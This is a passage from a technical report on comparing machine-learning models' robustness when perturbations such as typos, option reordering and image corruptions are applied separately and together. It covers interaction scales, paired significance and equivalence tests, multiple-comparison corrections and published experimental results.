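| Method | Predicted joint score | Model 1 (80) | Model 2 (70) | Model 3 (55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the drops | 70 | +10 | 0 | −15 |
| Multiply the shares of items kept | 71.1 | +8.9 | −1.1 | −16.1 |
| Multiply the effects on the odds | 64 | +16 | +6 | −9 |
| Multiply the effects on the error rate | 60 | +20 | +10 | −5 |

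Model 2 has no interaction, a slightly harmful one or a protective one, depending on the method. The predictions from adding and multiplying differ by (drop under A × drop under B) ÷ clean accuracy, which here is 10 × 10 ÷ 90 = 1.1. They agree only if one of the drops is zero, so when both factors affect accuracy, there must be an interaction on at least one of those two scales. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states the same rule for medical research. The difference is small for small drops but grows quickly. With a clean accuracy of 90 and two drops of 45, adding predicts a joint score of 0 and multiplying predicts 22.5.

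Psychologists have long known about this problem. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes an invented memory experiment in which the share of correct answers falls faster in one condition than in another. This doesn't establish that people forget faster in that condition, because the share of correct answers need not rise in proportion to the quality of the memory. Depending on the curve that connects them, memory quality may fall faster in that condition, equally fast in both, or faster in the other.

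According to Loftus, if all we know about the curve is that better memory means more correct answers, only crossover interactions are safe to interpret, where the order of the scores under one factor changes with the level of the other. Model 1 meets this condition. Adding B to clean items lowers its score from 90 to 80, but adding B to items already changed by A leaves it at 80. A rescaling that preserves order can't make two equal scores different, so it can't remove the interaction. Model 3's interaction is what Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, call removable, because it vanishes on a scale that treats the 10 points between 80 and 90 as equal to the 25 between 55 and 80.

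Interaction scores can also mislead when accuracy falls to the level of guessing, which is a floor of about 25% on a test with four answer options. Suppose a model scores 90% on clean items and 50% under each of two factors. Adding the drops predicts 10% for the combination, but accuracy will probably stop near 25%, which gives an interaction score of +15. The factors then seem to do less harm together than expected, but the score is positive only because of the floor. The floor can also hide an interaction. If the single-factor scores are 55% and 60%, the additive prediction is 25%, so a model reduced to guessing has an interaction score of zero even if the factors make each other more harmful. Two models at the floor will also look tied, so combining very severe changes can hide a real difference between them.

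### What a joint gap means when the models are tied

These difficulties mostly affect assessments of a single model and matter much less when comparing two models that tie on the clean items, under A alone, and under B alone.

Suppose both models score *c* when clean, *a* under A and *b* under B. Any formula that predicts the joint score from these three numbers alone, whether it adds, multiplies or uses odds, must give both models the same prediction *p*. If their actual joint scores are *J*₁ and *J*₂, they differ from the prediction by *J*₁ − *p* and *J*₂ − *p*. Subtracting the second from the first gives *J*₁ − *J*₂, the gap between the models' joint scores.

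Changing the scale doesn't affect this conclusion. Let *f* be any rescaling that preserves the order of scores. On the new scale, the interaction scores are *f*(*c*) − *f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*) + *f*(*J*₁) and *f*(*c*) − *f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*) + *f*(*J*₂). Subtracting the second from the first leaves *f*(*J*₁) − *f*(*J*₂), which is zero only if the joint scores are equal and otherwise has the same sign as the joint gap. So if tied models have different joint scores, their interactions differ on every scale. Model 3's interaction is always lower than Model 2's, whether Model 2's is positive, negative or zero. The argument also works for ten factors, or for several severities of each, provided that the models tie on every single-factor score in the formula.

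Near-equal models rarely tie exactly, and small differences can add up. Suppose one model scores 90 with neither factor and 80 with each factor alone, while another scores 91, 79 and 79. They are never more than a point apart on these tests, but adding the drops predicts a score of 70 for the first and 67 for the second when the factors are combined. With a margin of one point on each test, a joint gap of up to three points could therefore appear even if the models had the same interaction score. The 15-point gap between Models 2 and 3 is far too large to be explained this way.

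The gap also doesn't show which kind of interaction differs between the models. Model 1 beats Model 2 because both factors make it fail on the same inputs, which a tester could have seen from the single-factor records. Model 2 beats Model 3 because Model 3 has failures that occur only in the joint test.

### How perturbations can use up a model's margin

One explanation for failures that appear only when factors combine is that a perturbation can weaken an answer without changing it. A language model answering a multiple-choice question gives each option a raw score, called a logit, and picks the option with the highest one. The decision reserve is the correct option's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong options. If an item has a reserve of 5 and each of two perturbations lowers it by 3, the model still answers correctly under either one, with a reserve of 2. Under both, the reserve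 falls to −1 and the model picks a wrong option.

Suppose that A and B each take 3 from the reserve of every item. Either one alone breaks the items whose reserve is below 3, and both together break those below 6. If 10 correct items have reserves below 3, the single-factor scores are 80 and 80, as in the constructed example. The joint score depends on how many items have reserves between 3 and 6. It is 80 if there are none, 70 if there are 10 and 55 if there are 25. Three models could therefore have the joint scores in the example because they have different numbers of items in that range, which neither single-factor test measures. In this version, though, A and B would always break the same 10 items when applied separately.

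A tester who can see the logits could look for such items in advance. If an item's reserve falls from 5 to 2 under A alone and from 5 to 2 under B alone, adding the losses predicts a reserve of −1 when A and B are combined. If losses do add in this way, the tester could use the reserves to tell Models 2 and 3 apart, even though their right-or-wrong records don't distinguish them.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, found that the reserve predicts which correct answers will become wrong when a question is rewritten. They took 500 MMLU questions and six rewritten versions of each. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the originals correctly and failed on 193 of the 2,394 rewritten versions of those questions. In a random pair of one failed and one successful rewrite, the failed one's original question had the smaller reserve about 87% of the time. For Gemma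 4 31B, the figure was 79%.

These figures rose to 95% and 91% after adding two measurements from inside the model: how far the rewrite had moved its internal state at a certain layer, and how much that change had grown or shrunk a few layers later. The prediction worked on types of rewrite that the researchers had left out when fitting it, and including the type of rewrite as an input didn't improve it. The same answers therefore seem to be vulnerable to different types of rewrite. A preliminary AI check flagged three of the six types as having changed the task, but Qwen's failures were about as predictable among the rewrites that passed the check.

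Hu and colleagues also changed Qwen's internal state directly. For 187 rewrites on which Qwen had failed, they moved the state back toward its state on the original question. Moving it a quarter of the way restored 18% of the answers, halfway 51%, and all the way 81%. For 187 rewrites that had not broken the answer, they pushed the state further in the direction the rewrite had already moved it. Going 25% further broke 4.8% of the answers, and going 50% further broke 9.6%. Some of the answers that the rewrite had not broken were evidently close to failing.

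A perturbation's effect on the reserve depends on the direction of the internal change as well as its size. In a smaller set of 72 failures, moving the state halfway back restored about half of the answers, while random changes of the same size restored fewer than 3%. Some perturbations increase the reserve. Among rewrites that Qwen still answered correctly in one part of the study, 154 had lowered the correct answer's margin and 160 had raised it. Two perturbations may therefore do more harm together if they push in the same direction, or partly cancel if they push in opposite directions. Hu and colleagues did not apply two of these rewrites to the same question, so the experiment doesn't show whether the losses add up.

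They did combine rewrites with a different factor, the order of the answer options. They used ReClor, a reading test that requires logical reasoning, and kept 189 questions that Qwen answered correctly in all four orders they tried. Those questions had 538 rewrites, and Qwen got 32 of them wrong in at least one order. It got only 15 of the 32 wrong in the original order. The other 17 count as new failures in the accounting above, because Qwen got them wrong only after the options were also reordered, and reordering alone had caused no errors on the original questions.

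Many failures also disappeared when the order changed. The 15 rewrites that failed in the original order were each tested in three changed orders, and the reported totals imply at most five failures in those 45 tests. None of the 32 rewrites failed in all four orders. The numbers are small and come from one model, but they show that single-factor failures can be a poor guide to which items fail in combination, and that a factor can matter in combination even if it causes no drop by itself.

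A change to the prompt can also affect how a language model reaches its answer without changing the answer. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) split the log-odds of the correct answer into contributions from single words and groups of words in the question, then made trivial changes to the prompt template, such as writing "ANSWERS" in capitals. Even when the model's answer stayed the same, in their examples 60% to 80% of the strong contributions either changed sign or changed in size by more than a factor of two. These shifts can offset one another, so they need not reduce the total log-odds, and a test that records only the final answer would miss them.

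### The case against changing one factor at a time

Researchers who work with computer simulations have argued about one-at-a-time tests for years. Their field, sensitivity analysis, studies how much of the uncertainty in a model's output comes from uncertainty in its inputs, such as the growth rate and interest rate assumed in an economic model. Researchers often start from a set of standard values and change one input at a time. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) offers a geometric proof that this explores the possible combinations of input values very inefficiently.

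Suppose there are three inputs, each of which can vary over a range of length 1. All their combinations form a cube, with the standard values at its centre. Moving one input alone by up to half a unit in either direction can reach the middle of a face but never a corner. All the points tested this way lie inside or on the largest sphere that fits in the cube, and that sphere fills about 52% of the cube's volume. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only about 0.25% of the ten-dimensional cube. Even that figure overstates the coverage, because the tests lie only on ten lines through the centre.

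A robustness suite starts from the clean corner of its cube instead of the centre, but the result is the same. Tests that change only one factor stay within one unit of that corner, and the region within one unit again makes up 52% of the cube's volume for three factors and 0.25% for ten. The corner where all ten factors are at full severity is about 3.2 units away.

Testing one factor at a time is nevertheless widespread. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (2019), Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and judged that 42% had failed to explore the range of inputs properly. Their 2017 preprint suggests that researchers keep to the method partly because they trust their standard values and do not want to move far from them, and partly because a model is more likely to crash or misbehave when several inputs change. The preprint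 treats this second reason as an argument for changing inputs together, since this almost always uncovers errors in the model. The same argument could apply to testing a classifier before use.

Despite the geometric argument, single-factor tests can still choose the right model if the results in the large untested volume can be predicted from the results on the edges. Saltelli and colleagues accept one-at-a-time tests when the model is known to be linear. The condition is weaker for a robustness suite that runs every severity of every factor. Accuracy can fall along a curve as blur increases, and it is enough that the drops from different factors add together when the factors are combined.

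Volume also gives equal weight to every combination, including those that won't occur in practice. Few photographs combine ten corruptions at full severity, and a person couldn't recognize the object in many that did either. The geometry shows how much a single-factor suite leaves untested, but how much that matters depends on how the factors interact and how the models will be used.

### When single-factor tests are enough

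Single-factor tests are enough to compare two models if the models have the same interactions, even if those interactions are not zero. If two models both score 90 with neither factor and 80 with each factor alone, and both have an interaction score of −15, both will score 55 under the combination. Adding up the single-factor drops would predict 70, which overestimates both models but correctly predicts that they tie.

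It is difficult to know in advance whether factors interact in the same way in two models. A common origin makes this more plausible, but the 50 image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained with different random seeds already differed under single corruptions, so assuming that they respond identically to pairs would be risky. The safest evidence comes from testing the models on at least some of the combinations that matter.

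Single-factor tests are also enough if the factors do not occur together in use. A company that always presents answer options in the same order does not need to know how its model handles typos and shuffled options together. If the factors rarely occur together, a difference in how models handle the combination has little effect on average accuracy. Models 2 and 3 differ by 15 points when A and B are both present. If each factor occurs independently in 10% of cases, both are present in 1%, and the gap lowers Model 3's overall accuracy by 0.15 points relative to Model 2's.

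But many factors do not occur independently. Cameras often use longer exposures in poor light, which makes motion blur more likely. If A occurs in 10% of cases and B accompanies it half the time, the two coincide in 5% of cases and the difference in overall accuracy rises to 0.75 points. If the margin is half a point, that difference is large enough to decide between the two models. Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure when a single failure can cause serious harm. A car may rarely meet fog and motion blur together, but its lane-detection model still has to work when it does.

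## How is a difference in robustness between two models measured?

A tester can score a model across configurations by its average accuracy, its drop in accuracy from a single change, its accuracy in the worst configuration, or the share of items it gets right in every configuration. Two models can tie on one of these measures and differ on another, so the choice of measure should depend on how the model will be used. The tester then has to check whether chance alone could explain the difference between the models.

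### Measures for a single change

The simplest measure for a single change is the drop, in percentage points. The relative drop expresses it as a share of clean accuracy:

relative drop = (clean accuracy − accuracy under the change) ÷ clean accuracy

A fall in accuracy from 90% to 81% and a fall from 50% to 45% are both relative drops of 10%, though the first is nine percentage points and the second is five. When two models start with similar accuracy, comparing their absolute drops usually gives the same result as comparing their relative drops, because both absolute drops are divided by almost the same number.

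A model can lose less accuracy than another and still be less accurate after the change. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. They want to call the first more robust, although the second is still more accurate by one percentage point.

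Their solution is effective robustness, the accuracy a model has beyond what its clean accuracy predicts:

effective robustness = accuracy under the change − β(clean accuracy)

Here β is the accuracy expected under the change from an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimated it from 78 standard ImageNet classifiers. They converted each accuracy to log-odds, the logarithm of accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy), and fitted a straight line. If the line predicts 74% for the first model in the example and 83% for the second, their effective robustness is +1 and −7 points respectively.

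A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. On a test with video frames, classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause errors, were on average 6.7 points more accurate than the line predicted from their clean accuracy. But the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than an ordinary ResNet-50. The training had lowered their clean accuracy so much that their effective robustness did not make up for it.

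If two models have the same clean accuracy, the predicted accuracy β is the same for both, and the difference in effective robustness is the difference in accuracy under the change. If one model leads by one point on clean items and the line has a slope of 1.2 there, it should lead by 1.2 points under the change, and only a larger lead counts as extra robustness. The prediction also depends on the baseline models and the clean test set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out that the original method uses only one clean test set, which is a weakness if the models learned from different data.

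### Measures for a whole suite

The mean over configurations estimates how often a model will be right if every configuration is equally common. If some are more common, the tester can weight them accordingly. The worst-configuration score is the lowest accuracy in any one configuration, which matters if a user might always face that configuration, for example because their camera always produces blurred images. All-configuration accuracy is the share of items a model gets right in every configuration, which matters when the model should answer a question correctly however a user presents it.

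Suppose three models answer 100 items in four configurations. Each model gets the same 10 items wrong in every configuration. In Model P, typos, extra spaces and reordered options each cause errors on a different 10 of the other items. In Model Q, only reordering causes further errors, on 30 items. In Model R, all three changes cause errors on the same 10 additional items.

| | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
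|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Typos | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Extra spaces | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Reordered options | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Mean | 82.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Worst configuration | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| All-configuration accuracy | 60 | 60 | 80 |

P, Q and R have the same mean accuracy. P and Q also have the same all-configuration accuracy, but Q's accuracy in its worst configuration is 20 points lower than P's because all of Q's extra failures come from one change. P and R have the same accuracy as each other in each configuration, but R answers 20 more items correctly in all of them.

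All-configuration accuracy cannot exceed the worst-configuration score, and adding configurations can lower it but never raise it, so a comparison is fair only if both models are tested on the same set. Taori and colleagues used a version of this measure for video, requiring a classifier to be right on every frame in a group of neighbouring frames that look alike to people. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) applies the same idea to repeated runs, counting the problems a model solves in all three.

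Another measure is the change in a model's rank as conditions get harder. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) ranked 1,174 image classifiers by accuracy on ImageNet, before and after adding random noise to the images. Two of them, both vision transformers, had accuracies of 78.42% and 78.75% on the clean images and 30.50% and 59.65% on the noisy ones. The first fell from 921st place to 1,078th, and the second rose from 893rd to 539th.

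A rank also depends on which other models are in the list. These two were 28 places apart on clean images, though their scores differed by only a third of a point, because so many models had similar scores. To compare two models directly, a tester can calculate the gap between their scores at each severity. If one leads by two points on mild noise and trails by four on heavy noise, their order has reversed, and the tester needs to know which level is closer to real use. Kim and colleagues' comparison has only one noise level, so it can't show the level at which two models change places.

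### Item difficulty and prompt sensitivity

A model's answers can vary between right and wrong because some items are harder than others, or because the same item gets different results in different configurations. In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues separate these two sources of variance. Let *m* be the share of prompt versions in which a model gets a particular item right. Then:

- *V*(item) is the variance of *m* across items.
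- *V*(prompt) is the average of *m*(1 − *m*) across items.
- The brittleness share is *V*(prompt) ÷ [*V*(item) + *V*(prompt)].

An item adds nothing to *V*(prompt) if the model answers it correctly in every version or in none, and it adds the most if the model answers it correctly in half of them.

Model P answers 30 items correctly in three of the four configurations, and each contributes 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. *V*(prompt) is therefore 0.3 × 0.1875, or about 0.056. The variance of a right-or-wrong outcome is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the mean accuracy, so the total variance is 0.825 × 0.175, or about 0.144. The brittleness share is therefore 39%. Model Q also has 30 items that it gets wrong in only one configuration, so its share is 39% too, despite its much lower worst score. Model R's share is 13%.

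Romanou and colleagues found a brittleness share of roughly half for most of the open-weight models they tested, and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. To get one figure per model, they summed each variance across six benchmarks before dividing.

The share is easiest to interpret when two models have the same mean accuracy across the suite. Their total variance is then the same, so any difference in the share comes from a difference in *V*(prompt). The share can mislead when the models differ in accuracy. Suppose a model gets 92% of items right in every configuration and gets each of the other 8% wrong in one configuration out of four. Its mean accuracy is 98%, but its brittleness share is 77%, about twice Model P's, because it has hardly any other errors. The share also counts a change from wrong to right the same as a change from right to wrong, so a tester still needs the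 drop to know whether perturbations lower accuracy.

### Why one run per prompt is not enough

Language models often generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. With only one run per prompt, a tester can't tell this sampling noise from an effect of the prompt.

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of getting each item right, whatever the prompt, and a tester runs each of 16 versions of every item once. On a typical item, the model will be right in about 11 versions and wrong in five, which looks like sensitivity to wording. The calculated brittleness share would be about 94%, although the wording has no effect. All-configuration accuracy has a similar problem, because a model with a 98% chance of being right each time will get all 16 versions right on only about 72% of items.

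Repeating each prompt solves this, because any variation between runs of an identical prompt must be noise. The full decomposition then has three parts:

total variance = item difficulty + prompt sensitivity + variation between runs

Romanou and colleagues derive this version but ran each prompt only once, so they call their figure for prompt sensitivity an upper bound. The true figure should be close to the bound for models that answer almost deterministically, and could be well below it for others.

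Noise between runs can be large even when the total score hardly changes. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), the model Opus 5 correctly rejected nine of 18 flawed problems on the first run and eight on a second run of the same test, but its verdict changed on seven of them. If the second run had used reworded problems, those seven changes could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the wording.

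Averaging several runs also makes it easier to detect a real difference. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise caused by variation in a model's answers to the same question from the noise caused by testing on one particular sample of questions. More runs reduce only the first kind, but it was the larger of the two in most of the evaluations Wang studied. If two typical models with accuracies near 50% each answer HumanEval's 164 problems once, their accuracies must differ by about 8 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Averaging many answers to each problem reduces the required difference to 2 to 4 points.

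### A paired comparison

Suppose models X and Y answer the same 1,000 items under the same configuration. Only X is right on 35 items, and only Y is right on 25. On the other 940, both are right or both are wrong, so those items don't affect the gap in accuracy, which is (35 − 25) ÷ 1,000, or 1.0 percentage point.

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in this gap. Asare, Sagoe and Kissi (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, use the standard formula, where *b* and *c* are the numbers of items that only one model gets right and *n* is the number of items:

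standard error = √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*] ÷ *n*

Here that is √59.9 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.77 points.

McNemar's test checks whether the split of 35 to 25 is more uneven than expected by chance. If the models were equally accurate, each of the 60 items on which they differ would be equally likely to favour either one, like 60 tosses of a coin. The test statistic is (*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = 100 ÷ 60 = 1.67, which gives a *p* value of about 0.20. Equally accurate models would therefore produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five.

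Another version of the test, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities exactly, gives about 0.25. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions and concluded that the exact one is too cautious. They prefer either the simple formula or the mid-*p* version, a modified exact test that also gives 0.20 here. The conclusion here is the same with all three, but a tester should choose one before seeing the results.

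Pairing makes the comparison more precise because the models share easy and hard items. Wang writes the variance of the difference as

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

where the covariance, Cov, is larger the more the two models succeed and fail on the same items. If both models score about 80%, treating their results as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 1.8 points instead of 0.77. The benefit is usually smaller than this, since X and Y disagree on only 6% of items. Across more than 100,000 pairs of language models, Wang found that the standard error of a paired gap is often about the same as that of a single score, which here would be 1.3 points.

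The number of disagreements also determines how small a gap a test can detect. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, gives a formula for the smallest gap that a test at the 1% level would detect 80% of the time. This gap is about 3.42 × √(*d* ÷ *n*), where *d* is the share of items on which the models disagree and *n* is the number of items. For X and Y it is 2.6 points. With 26 items, about as many as the benchmark has in each language, and disagreement on a quarter of them, it is 34 points, so the benchmark doesn't rank models within a single language.

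### When is a tie established?

The *p* value of 0.20 means that the data are compatible with X and Y being equally accurate, but it does not show that they are. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.5 to 2.5 points, so the data are also compatible with X being half a point worse than Y or two and a half points better. A test with very few items would almost never find a significant difference, even between very different models.

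Lakens recommends two one-sided tests (TOST) for showing that a difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. Unlike an ordinary test, which assumes no difference, TOST assumes that the models differ by at least the margin, and the data have to rule this out in both directions.

Establishing equivalence within a margin of 2 points requires rejecting two hypotheses at the 5% level. The first is that X is 2 or more points worse than Y. The observed gap of 1.0 is 3 points above −2, or 3.9 standard errors, so this hypothesis is rejected. The second is that X is 2 or more points better than Y. The gap is only 1 point below +2, or 1.3 standard errors, which gives a *p* value of about 0.10. This hypothesis is not rejected, so the data do not establish equivalence.

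A tester can reach the same decision from a confidence interval. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, prove that TOST at the 5% level succeeds exactly when the 90% interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error at one end. For X and Y, the interval runs from −0.3 to 2.3 points. It includes zero but extends beyond the 2-point margin, so the experiment has shown neither a difference nor equivalence. A larger test of about 1,600 items would bring the interval inside the margin if the proportions stayed the same.

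Asare and colleagues had the same problem with two classifiers of images from inside the digestive tract. On 400 test images, ResNet50 got 11 right that a vision transformer got wrong, and the transformer got five right that ResNet50 got wrong. McNemar's test found no significant difference (*p* = 0.21), but the 90% interval for the difference in accuracy ran from 0 to 3.25 points, just outside their margin of 3, so it did not establish equivalence. They then used cross-validation, which splits the data into fifths and tests each fifth with new copies of the models trained on the other four, so that all 4,000 images served as test images. The gap was 0.43 points, with an interval from −0.33 to 1.18, which establishes equivalence within 3 points.

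That result covers only the conditions tested. A third classifier, MobileViT-S, had the highest accuracy, 95.5%, on the 400 images. But many images contained a small inset from the equipment, and when the researchers blacked it out, MobileViT-S lost 9.4 points while ResNet50 was not significantly affected. To claim that two models are equally robust, a tester needs an equivalence test on perturbed items as well as clean ones.

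Comparing two training methods takes more evidence than comparing two finished models, because training the same model again can change its score. Knopov and Shvai calculated that one comparison with two training runs per method had only about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence within its margin, even though the methods' scores were close. It would have needed about 12 runs per method for an 80% chance.

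### Why interactions need more data

A difference in robustness is calculated from more scores than a difference in accuracy, and each score adds its own chance error. The difference between two models' drops in accuracy uses four scores, the clean and perturbed accuracy of each model. One model's interaction score uses four (clean, A alone, B alone, and A and B together), so the difference between two models' interaction scores uses eight.

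At 80% accuracy on 1,000 items, one score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000), or 1.3 points. If every score came from a separate set of items, the variances would add, so a result calculated from four scores would have twice the standard error of one score, and a result from eight would have √8, or 2.8, times as much. The table shows these standard errors, along with those for scores that all come from the same items and have a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. Wang's finding implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the scores of two typical language models.

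| Quantity | Scores used | Standard error, separate items | Standard error, same items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's accuracy | 1 | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Gap between two models | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Difference between two models' drops | 4 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| One model's interaction score | 4 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Difference between two interaction scores | 8 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

A test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. Two models' interaction scores would therefore have to differ by 10 points if the models were tested on separate items, or by 7 points if they were tested on the same items and the correlation was 0.5.

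If every pair of scores has correlation *r*, pairing multiplies the standard error of each comparison by √(1 − *r*), so a higher correlation reduces it more, and a correlation of 0.75 halves it. In practice the correlations differ from pair to pair, but a tester can avoid assuming any value by calculating the interaction separately for each item. The interaction is clean − A − B + joint, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The tester subtracts one model's interaction from the other's for each item, then divides the standard deviation of these differences by √*n*, where *n* is the number of items, to get the standard error.

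Two models might behave identically except that one has extra failures on 15% of items when A and B are combined, like Models 2 and 3 in the constructed example of joint failures. The item-by-item difference is then 1 on 15% of items and 0 on the rest, so the standard error with 1,000 items is √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 1,000), or 1.1 points. Treating the eight scores as unrelated would give a standard error of 3.6 points. Real models also differ on other items and from run to run, so pairing would reduce their standard error less.

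When two models have the same accuracy on clean items and under each factor alone, the gap in their joint accuracy equals the difference between their interaction scores but is much easier to measure. With a correlation of 0.5, detecting a two-point gap in joint accuracy takes about 3,100 items, while detecting a two-point difference in interaction scores takes about 12,500. Joint scores are enough to show which model does better under the combined factors, but interaction scores are needed to find out whether a joint gap is larger than the single-factor results would predict.

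### Testing many configurations

False positives also add up when a tester compares just two models on a large suite. If the models were equally accurate on all 75 corrupted image sets in ImageNet-C, an average of 3.75 comparisons (75 × 0.05) would look significant at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 98%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each *p* value must be below 0.05 ÷ 75, or 0.00067. The Holm correction gives the same protection but can detect more real differences. The tester sorts the *p* values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 ÷ 75, the second with 0.05 ÷ 74, and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. With either correction, the chance of even one false positive is at most 5%, even when the tests share items and so tend to err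 together.

If four tests give *p* values of 0.001, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.040, the Bonferroni correction compares each with 0.0125, so only the first is significant. Holm's method compares them in turn with 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two are significant and the third is not. Testing stops there, so the fourth doesn't count as significant although it is below 0.05.

The correction makes real differences harder to find. With a standard error of 0.77 points, a gap of 1.5 points is significant in a single planned test, but the largest of 75 gaps must be at least 2.6 points to be significant. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) advises researchers to name the main comparison in advance and apply a correction to the rest. For long lists of tests, it recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives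 among the significant results. The procedure would count all four *p* values in the example as significant, so it suits a search for possible weaknesses better than a final choice between two models.

The worst-configuration score is biased downward because the tester picks the lowest of many noisy results, which is a form of repeated testing. If a model's true accuracy were 80% in all 75 configurations, with 1,000 separate items in each, the lowest observed score would average about 77%. A tester can avoid this bias by using half of the items to find the worst configuration and the other half to measure accuracy in it.

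Measures such as all-configuration accuracy and the brittleness share also need an estimate of uncertainty, which a paired bootstrap can provide. From a test of 1,000 items, the tester draws 1,000 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some items appear several times and others not at all. For each drawn item, the tester includes both models' answers in every configuration. The tester then calculates the difference between the models on this sample and repeats the process, typically 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these differences form a 95% confidence interval.

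The tester must draw whole questions, each with all its versions, rather than single answers. If 1,000 questions each appear in 16 versions, there are 16,000 answers but only 1,000 independent questions. Treating all the answers as independent could make the standard error of mean accuracy up to four times too small, since √16 = 4. Krishnamachari describes the same mistake in network research: treating a million data packets simulated in a single run as a million separate experiments.

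The meaning of the interval also depends on what the tester resamples. Romanou and colleagues resampled their six benchmarks, so their intervals show how much a model's average drop might change with a different selection of benchmarks. Resampling items instead shows how much the drop might change with different questions of the same kind. Neither method includes the effect of training the model again, since measuring that would require several trained copies.

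## What have experiments found when perturbations are applied separately and together?

In most experiments with language and multimodal models, the drop from combined perturbations was close to the sum of the separate drops, or smaller. In some it was larger, and on the same benchmark the combined drop can be larger than the sum for one model and smaller for another. Among models with nearly equal accuracy, combining perturbations widened some gaps, left others unchanged and, in one pair, removed a lead that a single-factor test had shown. The clearest case of models that tied under single perturbations but differed under combined ones comes from a 2023 image experiment.

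### Second-language English with typos

Liu and colleagues tested the small open models Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, along with GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on six benchmarks. Each prompt had four versions: the original, one in simulated second-language English, one with typos and one with both. A rule-based program rewrote the prompts in eight styles, loosely modelled on how a first language such as Arabic or French influences a person's English. It left out articles, changed the word order and simplified sentences. A second program inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped letters at one of three rates. For the combined version, it added typos to the rewritten prompts.

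Three of the benchmarks, MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, have one right answer per item. In HellaSwag, the right answer is the most plausible continuation of a passage. The other three, IFEval, MT-Bench and AlpacaFarm, require free-text replies. MT-Bench is a set of conversations in which a language model rates each reply from 0 to 5. For AlpacaFarm, the language model compares each reply with a fixed reference.

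The table gives the average interaction scores in percentage points, with MT-Bench converted to a percentage of its five-point scale. A positive score means the combined effect of the perturbations was smaller than the sum of their separate effects (subadditive). The GSM8K scores for single models and the MMLU average are calculated from the published results.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3-8B | All four |
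|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.0 | +1.3 | +0.4 | +11.2 | +3.2 |
| GSM8K | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.1 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| HellaSwag | – | – | – | – | +0.9 |
| IFEval | – | – | – | – | +1.0 |
| AlpacaFarm | −2.7 | −0.8 | −2.4 | −1.1 | −1.8 |
| MT-Bench | −1.2 | −3.0 | +2.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The MMLU average is positive almost entirely because of LLaMA. A score of +11.2 would result if, for example, second-language English lowered the model's accuracy by 20 points, typos lowered it by 15, and the two together lowered it by about 24 instead of 35. This could happen if both perturbations made the model fail on some of the same questions. It could also happen if accuracy reached a floor, because the answer options stayed intact and a model that can't follow the question can still pick a plausible option.

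On GSM8K, the effects of style and typos are close to additive for every combination of model, style and typo rate. Liu and colleagues report that the interaction scores for these combinations have a standard deviation of 5.7 points, but this seems too high. The 96 scores calculated from their published accuracies all lie between −3.1 and +4.0, with a standard deviation of about 1.5.

The largest interaction on this benchmark, for LLaMA with the Portuguese-informed style and the most typos, is positive or negative depending on the scale. LLaMA solved 76.9% of the original problems, 52.7% after rewriting, 58.1% with typos and 37.9% with both. Adding the two drops predicts 33.9% with both, so the interaction is +4.0 percentage points. Multiplying the shares of correct answers kept after each change predicts 39.8%, so the interaction is −1.9 points.

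On MT-Bench, Qwen averages +0.12 and DeepSeek −0.15 on the original 0-to-5 scale, a difference that isn't visible in the average over all four models. But these scores depend on the judge. Members of the research team rated 96 replies, 24 from each version of the prompts. The judge's scores were 0.37 higher than theirs on the original prompts, 0.32 lower on prompts with typos, and 0.03 lower on each of the other two versions.

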